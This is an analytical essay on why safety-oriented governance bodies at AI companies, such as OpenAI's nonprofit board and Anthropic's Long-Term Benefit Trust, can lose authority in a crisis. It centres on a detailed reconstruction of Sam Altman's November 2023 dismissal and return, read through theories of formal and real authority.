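# Why novel safety-oriented governance structures break down in a crisis

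## What these oversight bodies are and how a crisis tests them

Most companies answer to their shareholders. A few, among them the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, have given some power to another body, whose job is to hold the company to a mission other than profit. This oversight body may be a charity's board, a trust, a committee or a council of outside experts. It matters mostly on the rare occasions when the mission conflicts with profit. Anthropic introduces its own version in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it says it does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It traces the need for the trust to "the potential for extreme events".

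Several of these bodies have lost their authority on such occasions, and not always because they lacked legal power. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). This happened without a court ruling or shareholder vote against the board.

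### Who normally controls a company

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a company's business under the direction of its board, "except as may be otherwise provided" by law or in its charter. That exception lets founders move powers away from their usual holders.

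Directors owe fiduciary duties, legal obligations to use their power for someone else's benefit rather than their own. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, directors owe the company and its shareholders loyalty (they may not put their own interests first) and care (they must inform themselves before deciding). Courts enforce both duties, but under the "business judgment rule" a judge will not second-guess a careful, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

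So directors have little to fear from a judge who merely disagrees with them. Shareholders are a greater threat, since only they can elect, remove and sue directors. Companies also often pay directors in stock. Anthropic concludes that all the main mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors toward shareholders' financial interests. An oversight body is an attempt to change one or more of those mechanisms.

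### Four families of oversight body

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints and removes the directors of a business. The OpenAI Foundation has this control over OpenAI's commercial arm, in which it also owns a 26% stake. Under the foundation's agreement with California's attorney general, Stokel-Walker reports, its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, says in its *November update* that the foundation has an exclusive right to hire the business's directors but a non-exclusive right to fire them.

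A benefit trust is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve a purpose rather than to manage property for named people. Its trustees hold a special share that carries the right to elect directors. The best-known example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the company's board but has no vote on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. The trustees also have no authority over day-to-day management and strategy under the filing, as Popular AI notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They therefore influence the company mainly through the directors they elect.

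A company with a mission-locked board has a normal board, but the law or the charter writes a mission into the directors' duties, so the company need not have a separate overseer. How strictly the mission binds directors varies a good deal. Under OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the commercial company must consider only the mission when it makes safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). Most mission-locked boards have a looser duty to weigh the mission against other things. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine this device with others. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's directors would keep their public benefit obligations even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

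Stakeholder and ethics councils are the most common and usually the weakest. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) describes corporate AI ethics boards as panels of ethicists, lawyers, scientists and business leaders who draft principles, review projects, investigate complaints and make recommendations. Some proposals go much further. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests oversight boards made up of members of the public chosen by lottery, or a trust that is run by such a group and holds a "golden share" that can outvote all other shares.

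| Family | What it may decide | Who appoints it | Who pays it | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Who directs the business; at OpenAI, also whether a model release goes ahead | Usually its own sitting directors | The charity, whose wealth may consist largely of shares in the business | The charity's board, within limits that state attorneys general police |
| Benefit trust | Who fills some or most board seats | At Anthropic, the company at first, then the sitting trustees | At Anthropic, the company supplies resources on request; trustees hold no financial stake | Whoever the trust's terms name, which may include shareholders |
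| Mission-locked board | Everything a board normally decides, including who is chief executive | Shareholders, or whoever the charter names | The company, often in stock | Directors and shareholders, by changing the charter |
| Stakeholder or ethics council | Usually nothing binding | Usually the company's management | Usually the company | Usually the company's management |

A body's title is a poor guide to its powers, which are listed in the second column. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks every organization that builds or uses advanced AI who can stop a system, and does not count a right to recommend stopping, request a delay or publish concerns. Most councils fail that test. A benefit trust passes only indirectly, because its trustees would have to find directors willing to give the order. The SSC passes outright. But direct power is not necessarily secure, as the OpenAI board's direct power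 over the chief executive's job showed in 2023.

The last column is easy to overlook when there is no conflict. The LTBT's share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). But on the terms that its lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers present this as a failsafe that protects shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the newer terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

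### What a public benefit corporation leaves open

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware created in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially.

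The statute changes directors' duties by requiring them to balance competing interests, but it sets no weights and leaves the balance almost entirely up to them. A decision satisfies their duties if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, in a dispute over a financing that let investors raise their holding from about 25% of a company to nearly 85%. The court applied this protection and dismissed the shareholders' claims. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, take the ruling to mean that PBC boards should have significant protection and flexibility. That flexibility covers a board that gives up revenue to delay a risky product, but it would equally cover one that released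 the product after an informed discussion.

The public, which the company is supposed to benefit, gets no vote. Directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. They must report on the company's progress at least every two years, but only to shareholders, and only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance competing interests. Leaving the form has also become easier. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware dropped the supermajority vote required to convert into or out of PBC status. Anthropic says it added a trust because the PBC form lets directors lawfully weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone other than shareholders.

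### Formal authority, real authority and legitimacy

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a distinction that is central to understanding why these oversight bodies break down in a crisis. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over what happens, whoever holds that right. Shareholders have formal authority over directors, and directors over executives, yet executives often dominate the board.

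Their model has a principal, such as a board, who holds formal authority, and an agent, such as the management, who proposes projects. Each may or may not learn how good the available projects are. Let *p* be the probability that the principal learns this and *q* the probability that the agent does. An informed principal picks her own favorite project. An uninformed principal does best to approve whatever an informed agent suggests, for fear of choosing something worse. If the principal's favorite is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favorite is worth on average a fraction α of that, her expected payoff is

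*pB* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*B* − the cost of becoming informed.

The middle term covers the decisions that the agent really makes. Its probability, (1 − *p*)*q*, grows when the principal has too much to do or too little time. Suppose that managers always understand the proposals (*q* = 1) and that in a quiet year the board has time to understand nine in ten. The managers' preferences then settle one in ten. If an emergency cuts the board's chance of understanding a proposal to three in ten, the managers' preferences settle seven in ten under the same charter.

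This explains why a board approves what it should have questioned, but not why OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then could not make the dismissal last. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model because the superior's decisions in it always leave the subordinate with something to gain. They add that a right to quit emerges naturally once the superior's choice can impose a substantial loss on the subordinate. An overseer who dismisses a popular chief executive or blocks a lucrative product can impose such a loss on subordinates.

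Whether people obey an oversight body depends partly on its legitimacy, meaning that those affected accept its right to decide even when they dislike the decision. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's older definition of authority, in which a worker accepts a boss's choices only while they stay inside an "area of acceptance". Legitimacy and salary both enlarge that area, but people who comply only for the salary have no reason to continue once someone else offers the same pay.

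In this report, a crisis is a short period in which an oversight body must act against strong interests or be seen not to. The body has less time to investigate, and the people whose interests are threatened have a motive to resist and usually the means. Years of smooth relations are weak evidence of how a body would fare in a crisis, because an overseer that has only approved what management already wanted has not tested whose preference would win if they disagreed.

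### Overruled, bypassed, dissolved or silent

People tend to say that an oversight body "failed" when they mean one of four rather different things.

An oversight body's decision may be overruled, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. Most of the directors who had made that decision also left, but the institution survived, and the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business. Replacing a body's members can therefore end its resistance without changing its powers.

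An oversight body is bypassed when others make a decision somewhere it has no say, or tell it too late. The order of steps in a release procedure can therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide on a deployment, then share the decision with the board and the LTBT before going ahead. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though the SSC can halt the release. Neither procedure is itself a bypass, but the value of advance notice depends on what the recipient can do before the launch.

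Dissolution is simpler. Whoever holds the power listed in the table's last column abolishes the body or withdraws its mandate. This is generally lawful and doesn't require persuading the body first.

An oversight body that never acts is the hardest to interpret. It may be captive or badly informed, or nothing may have gone wrong. Its inactivity may even be a sign of strength, if managers drop plans that they expect it to block. Aghion and Tirole observe that a superior can build a reputation for leaving small matters alone and stepping in only on important ones. Outsiders can seldom tell which explanation is right, since companies need not publish much about how they govern themselves, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker. Occasionally outsiders can see that a power is going unused. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the board seats that the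 LTBT fills fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, and the chief executive could break a tied vote in the meantime. Even this delay might reflect a careful search rather than a lack of will.

Some critics think silence is normal for these bodies. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that all three, despite their different legal forms, resolve tensions between mission and money in favor of money. If that is right, most failures leave no record because nobody forces a confrontation. Anthropic would presumably reply that mission and money do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. A run of profitable decisions is consistent with both views, so telling them apart requires cases in which an overseer had a clear reason to refuse.

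An oversight body succeeds in a crisis if its own informed judgment about the mission settles the outcome, even if its first decision doesn't stand. A board might dismiss a chief executive on bad information, learn better within the week and reverse itself, and it would have used its authority both times. A fair way to check is to ask whether the board reversed itself because the facts had changed or because others had made it harder to stand firm.

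It can be hard to distinguish a board that is giving in to pressure from one that is exercising its own judgment. If most of the staff threaten to leave, the board may be right to yield, because a company with no staff cannot pursue its mission. Even then, the people who made the threat have determined the board's options and hold the real authority. Holding firm does not show that a board has judged well, either. An independent review attributed the OpenAI dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore good evidence about whether a board can make an unpopular decision last, but much weaker evidence about whether a board would stop a dangerous model.

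## How OpenAI's nonprofit board lost control in November 2023

The dismissal of Sam Altman left behind more evidence than most boardroom fights do. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main funder in the early years, sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission, and the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026 put most of the people involved in the dismissal under oath. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. None of the witnesses was neutral. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their seats on the board. Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, which Musk was also suing. Ilya Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Even so, they agree on much of what happened.

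### The charity, its subsidiary and Microsoft

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. The subsidiary was "capped-profit", meaning that investors could earn only up to a set limit and anything above it would go to the charity. The charity's board governed both, as OpenAI (2023) noted in the statement announcing Altman's removal. The cap still allowed large returns. In January 2023 Microsoft's president sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, as GeekWire reported from the trial.

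Six people sat on the charity's board in early November 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors made up half the board, so they needed an insider's vote to get a majority.

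Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but OpenAI could hardly function without Microsoft. It was the largest investor, it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it held rights to the technology, including an exclusive license to the language model GPT-3 from 2020. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and come to depend heavily on OpenAI's research. This dependence gave Microsoft a strong reason to keep OpenAI's researchers together, even if they no longer worked for OpenAI.

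During the crisis Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". At the trial, he said he had been describing the technology, with Microsoft's computing below OpenAI and Microsoft products such as Copilot above it (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, took the remark to mean complete control and called it "terrifying" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, in the same live coverage). Both readings could be right, because a company that can keep the technology running without its partner has influence even without a board vote.

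Employees, unlike the independent directors, also had money at stake that month, because OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written during the crisis, put the holdings of key employees at $10 million or more each and assumed that the dismissal had ended the planned sale.

### What the directors knew and how they knew it

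McCauley told the court that when she joined the board in 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure because it was designed to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. By 2023, according to an account of her testimony in The Mendocino Voice (2026), the directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them.

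The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner learned of from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little, and that it led her to believe Altman did not want to help the board do its job. Zilis, also a director at the time, said the entire board had objected to not being told in advance. The directors also believed Altman had not been fully open about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund.

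The directors still needed an insider's vote. In his October 2025 deposition, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the board was "obviously friendly" with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and the other independent directors, who asked him for supporting evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a self-deleting email and left Altman out because, he said, Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

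The memo had serious weaknesses as evidence. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated her claims about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, without checking either claim. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the colleagues named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. One section concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

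The independent directors did little to fill the gaps. Toner testified that they did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, obtain either man's personnel file, or seek views from Microsoft, other investors or customers. But they could draw on their own experience, which matched the memo's main charge.

A dispute over Toner's board seat seems to have triggered the crisis. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Toner said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Lawyers at the trial examined one such conversation, in which Altman had told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign. That director denied saying so. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, that he had discussed Toner's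 removal with Altman, and that he had at one point supported it. So Altman may have misreported one director's view while being right that Toner had lost support.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman testified that he considers himself honest and trustworthy.

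### From the vote to the reversal

According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document on Thursday, November 16, that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. When they announced this publicly on Friday, the only reason they gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as an employee under Murati. They wrote that they anticipated "a seamless transition".

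Brockman quit the same day. McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that these were not among them. The four directors had agreed to remove Altman without agreeing on how much damage to the company the mission could justify.

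By Saturday, the day after the dismissal, Microsoft had prepared to hire OpenAI's staff. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, drawing on court filings, describes a message that Nadella forwarded to Altman that day. According to the message, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. The subsidiary could take in the whole OpenAI team, at an estimated cost of about $25 billion, nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*) and that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or going to Google or to Musk.

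Over the weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have led the combined company. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. In his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, but he recalled that she was the most supportive of the directors and that he was "very unhappy" about the plan. Toner publicly disputed his account when the deposition came out, as the Marketing AI Institute noted. She testified that the merger was worth considering "among our set of difficult options". Sutskever said that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. A merger would have given the board new managers and perhaps replacements for some of the researchers who left, both of which it lacked.

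Meanwhile the board was negotiating with Altman. It is unclear how close he came to returning that weekend. He texted Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", but she told him they were convinced he had to go. D'Angelo was looking for an arrangement that the other directors would accept, and Altman and Nadella had turned one down. Murati, whom the board had chosen two days earlier to run the company, had tried to rehire Altman. On Sunday the directors said they stood by their decision to fire him and replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear, who had previously run the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Murati told Altman that things looked "directionally very bad".

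Early on Monday, November 20, Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman. Within hours of becoming the board's second interim chief, Shear promised an investigation into the dismissal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023). So he, too, was publicly unconvinced by the board's decision.

Employees then used Microsoft's offer as leverage against the board. More than 750 of them, out of about 770 according to press reports at the time, signed a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They also complained that the board had acted against the company's interests by replacing Murati, who was the first to sign. Before the directors received the letter, Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", since the directors didn't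 care if everyone quit and only wanted to keep Altman's "hand" off AGI (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI aims to build).

Sutskever signed too. He testified that he had wanted to prevent the company's destruction and was not worried about losing his equity, although he held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). The three independent directors still had a majority without him, and nobody outside the board could vote them out. But on Monday morning Murati told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed.

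Altman and the board settled on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors: Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The new board would commission an independent review, and Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board. Altman's return became official in his message of November 29, which OpenAI published. In it, he thanked Microsoft and wrote that it had been ready to welcome everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". He also wrote that no employee had left. The share sale later went ahead.

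In exchange for resigning, the outgoing directors kept Altman off the board for the time being, kept one of their own on it, and secured an inquiry into his conduct. But Microsoft had a say in who joined the board next. Altman and others asked Nadella about possible new directors, and he objected to two of them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former Gates Foundation chief executive, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his views. Legally that was true, but the previous directors had just seen how leaving Microsoft out of a decision could backfire.

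### Why the board explained so little

Nadella spoke to several directors during the crisis but could not find out why they had fired Altman. He told the jury that he never received "a specific answer", in the words of the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*, and guessed that jealousy might have played a part. The board's Sunday statement added hardly anything to Friday's. Employees therefore had to choose between trusting a chief executive they knew and accepting an accusation that the board had not supported with any examples.

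The testimony partly explains the board's silence. The directors had planned in secret because they expected Altman to block them if he found out, so they had prepared nobody for the news. Their complaint was also hard to explain in public because it rested on many small incidents, several of which they knew about only through Sutskever and Murati. Publishing Murati's screenshots would have exposed her as the source, and by that weekend she was working to bring Altman back.

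Toner laid much of the blame on Murati. She testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and showed no interest in telling her staff that her conversations with the directors had helped bring it about. Murati would serve as interim chief only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati was watching the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind", because Toner thought Murati's support would have legitimized the decision.

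Murati gave a different account. She stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related", and she had raised many of them with him directly in 2022. Criticizing his management did not necessarily mean that she wanted the board to remove him overnight. She complained that the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and she believed the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Neither account explains why the directors announced Murati's appointment before making sure that she would defend it.

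### The review of March 2024

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings and returned Altman to the board.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors. It found that the directors had not been acting on worries about unsafe or insecure products, how fast OpenAI was moving, the state of its finances, or what it had told customers, investors and business partners. It also found that the board's public explanation was accurate, but that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company. The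 firm concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

A board can dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in him, even without proof of misconduct that compels it to do so. That conclusion therefore does not mean that the board was wrong. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that a chief executive's failure to give the board complete and reliable information is unacceptable. Schizer was charging Musk $1,500 an hour and working from facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. WilmerHale's summary did not describe Altman as candid, and it endorsed as accurate a statement accusing him of a lack of candor.

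OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. This is the main criticism of the review, because outsiders cannot tell which allegations the lawyers examined or what they concluded. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the episode, because she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened. Another possible objection is that the two directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. But Sutskever, who had good reason to be suspicious, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence.

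Some of the trial evidence seems to conflict with the finding about safety. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists a release of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Field includes OpenAI's safety processes among the subjects Altman had allegedly misled people about. McCauley said the directors' doubts about their oversight had grown just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

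These accounts are probably compatible. The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, some of which was about safety. They did not fire him to stop a particular model, and nobody testified that they did. WilmerHale's description of the immediate cause seems right, but the dispute could still have a bearing on safety, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's word cannot judge whether a product is safe.

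### Poor execution or a flawed structure

The simplest explanation for the board's defeat came from Sutskever, who testified that the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced". Nadella called it "amateur city". The directors' conduct supports both men. They relied on a memo that they had not checked, appointed a successor who did not want Altman gone, and surprised the investor whose computers the company ran on. Then they failed to explain themselves. Sutskever had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way", which suggests that the directors knew little about the company's employees.

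On this view, nonprofit control was a sound arrangement that the board used clumsily. The new board seems to have agreed. Along with the review, it announced new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline, and three directors with experience of running or advising large organizations. The SSC, which can halt a release, came later. These changes might help a board reach and defend a better decision, but they would not prevent employees from leaving or Microsoft from hiring them.

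Others blame the structure. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued within weeks that the nonprofit "firewall" was too weak to withstand the power of money. The charity controlled a company whose value lay mostly in its researchers, who were free to leave. A rich partner with rights to the technology was ready to employ them all, and the share sale gave them a reason to want the old arrangement back quickly. If the employees' threat to leave was credible, any board would have had to choose between taking Altman back and governing an empty company. The next section covers the theory of such exit threats.

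The board's position also seems to explain some of its mistakes better than inexperience does. A full inquiry would have meant interviewing executives who reported to Altman, and he would have learned of it within hours. Warning Microsoft would have alerted the partner most likely to take his side, and Microsoft needed only a day to prepare an alternative to working at OpenAI. It is hard to see how the directors could have been thorough while keeping their plans secret. Inexperience better explains why they still gave no examples after the firing, when secrecy no longer served any purpose.

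The best evidence that a better explanation would not have saved the decision is that Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter demanding Altman's return. They had assembled the case against him and knew it better than anyone. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, yet he changed sides within three days of the firing. He feared for the company, and gave no sign that his opinion of Altman had improved. Since he wrote the memo and still gave in, it seems unlikely that reading it would have persuaded several hundred employees to hold out.

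But Murati and Sutskever changed their minds when a mass departure already looked likely, and a better-prepared board might have kept things from reaching that point. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, also signed the letter. She told the jury she did so only because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. People who sign for that reason are responding to what they think everyone else will do. If Murati had told the staff on Friday afternoon that she had raised many of these concerns herself, fewer employees might have expected a walkout, and fewer might then have joined one.

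On balance, the structural explanation fits somewhat better. A competent board could probably have gained time and better terms, perhaps including an orderly departure for Altman some months later. It is much less likely that it could have removed him within a week, against the wishes of Microsoft and most of the senior staff, and kept the company intact. That would have required employees to give up a lot of money on the word of directors most of them hardly knew.

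The order in which people signed the letter could change that judgment. If most signed only after Nadella's offer on Monday, the offer mattered more than anger about the board's silence. If hundreds had already signed by Sunday, the board's conduct would look more important. What Murati told the directors before they voted could also change the judgment. If she promised to back them but gave way once Microsoft and her colleagues took Altman's side, even careful preparation was not enough. If they never asked her, they made a mistake that almost any experienced director would have avoided. WilmerHale's full report may well settle that point, since the firm interviewed former directors and executives while their memories were fresh.

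Evidence from other companies would be more useful because it would not depend on a few people's memories. The most informative case would be a board that prepared thoroughly, dismissed a popular founder while a large share sale was pending and a wealthy partner stood ready to hire the staff, and made the dismissal last. Even one such case would show that the structure can work. If well-prepared boards in that position kept losing, appointing better directors would not help much.

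## Why a legal right to decide may not be obeyed

The OpenAI board kept its legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Writers on organizations have tried since at least the 1930s to explain why people sometimes do not obey those with the legal right to decide. They disagree about why people comply, and therefore about what a board needs to be obeyed.

### Authority as something people accept

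Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. To accept it, the person must understand it, believe that it fits the organization's purpose, find it compatible with their own interests as a whole, and be able to carry it out. Most orders meet these conditions without anyone giving them much thought, and Barnard said that these orders fall within a "zone of indifference". Herbert Simon's "area of acceptance" is much the same idea.

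OpenAI's employees were able to keep working under a new CEO, as the board wanted. But the board had given them no way to judge whether dismissing Sam Altman served the mission, and many of them stood to lose money because of it.

Barnard thought that organizations don't fall apart whenever someone dislikes an order largely because of peer pressure. Employees benefit from an organization that works, so they discourage colleagues from defying orders that most of them find acceptable. The same pressure can work against a board once most of the staff reject its decision. Some OpenAI employees later said they had felt pressure to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, according to Wccftech's summary of a Business Insider report.

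Barnard later doubted his emphasis on executive authority. *Barnard's Regret* recounts that, nearly two decades after his book, he came to believe that moral responsibility might be a more powerful guide to what people do. The article proposes that "ethical acceptance" describes compliance better than self-interested indifference does. This is awkward for a company with a mission, because it attracts people who care about the mission and have their own opinions about what it requires. The decisions that an oversight body exists to make are the ones they are least likely to be indifferent to.

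### Leaving, complaining and the cost of overruling people

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two responses to an organization that is getting worse. Members can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). The possibility of exit makes complaints more powerful, because leaders have a reason to listen to people they might lose. Actual departures tend to weaken voice, because those who leave are no longer there to complain. Loyalty makes members slower to leave and more inclined to try voice first, but a loyal member's threat to leave can carry particular weight.

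The employees' letter was voice backed by the threat of exit, and it worked without a mass departure. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns Hirschman's argument into a game in which exit causes losses and leaders can prevent it by changing their policy. Voice causes losses too, but it gives members a share of the gain from avoiding exit.

Aghion and Tirole mostly explain how managers gain real authority when a board is too poorly informed to overrule them. That does not fit a board that has already overruled its managers, but two of their extensions are more helpful. In one, a superior lets subordinates act and can step in afterwards only by a damaging route, such as an impeachment or a large payoff to a departing executive. The superior then intervenes only when leaving things alone would do more damage. Aghion and Tirole take the damage from intervening as given, but in a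 staff revolt the staff largely determine it, and they can increase it after the board has acted.

The other extension asks which decisions a superior should give away to keep subordinates willing to take part at all. Aghion and Tirole compare what each side loses when the other chooses:

*B*(1 − α) / *b*(1 − β)

As before, *B* is the value to the board of its own favorite option, and α is the fraction of that value it still gets on average when the staff choose. *b* and β are the corresponding quantities for the staff. If the ratio is low, the decision matters more to the staff, and the board does better to let them make it. A board that keeps such a decision has to compensate the staff with higher pay or control over something else. At OpenAI, the choice of chief executive mattered a great deal to both sides, and the board had little to offer in compensation, having just put the staff's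 share sale in doubt.

### Rules that people expect others to defend

Constitutions have a similar problem, because a document cannot stop a ruler who ignores it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defense of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler who needs citizens' support will respect limits if enough citizens would respond to a violation by withdrawing that support together. Someone who resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. The limits are therefore stable only when respecting them is in officials' own interest.

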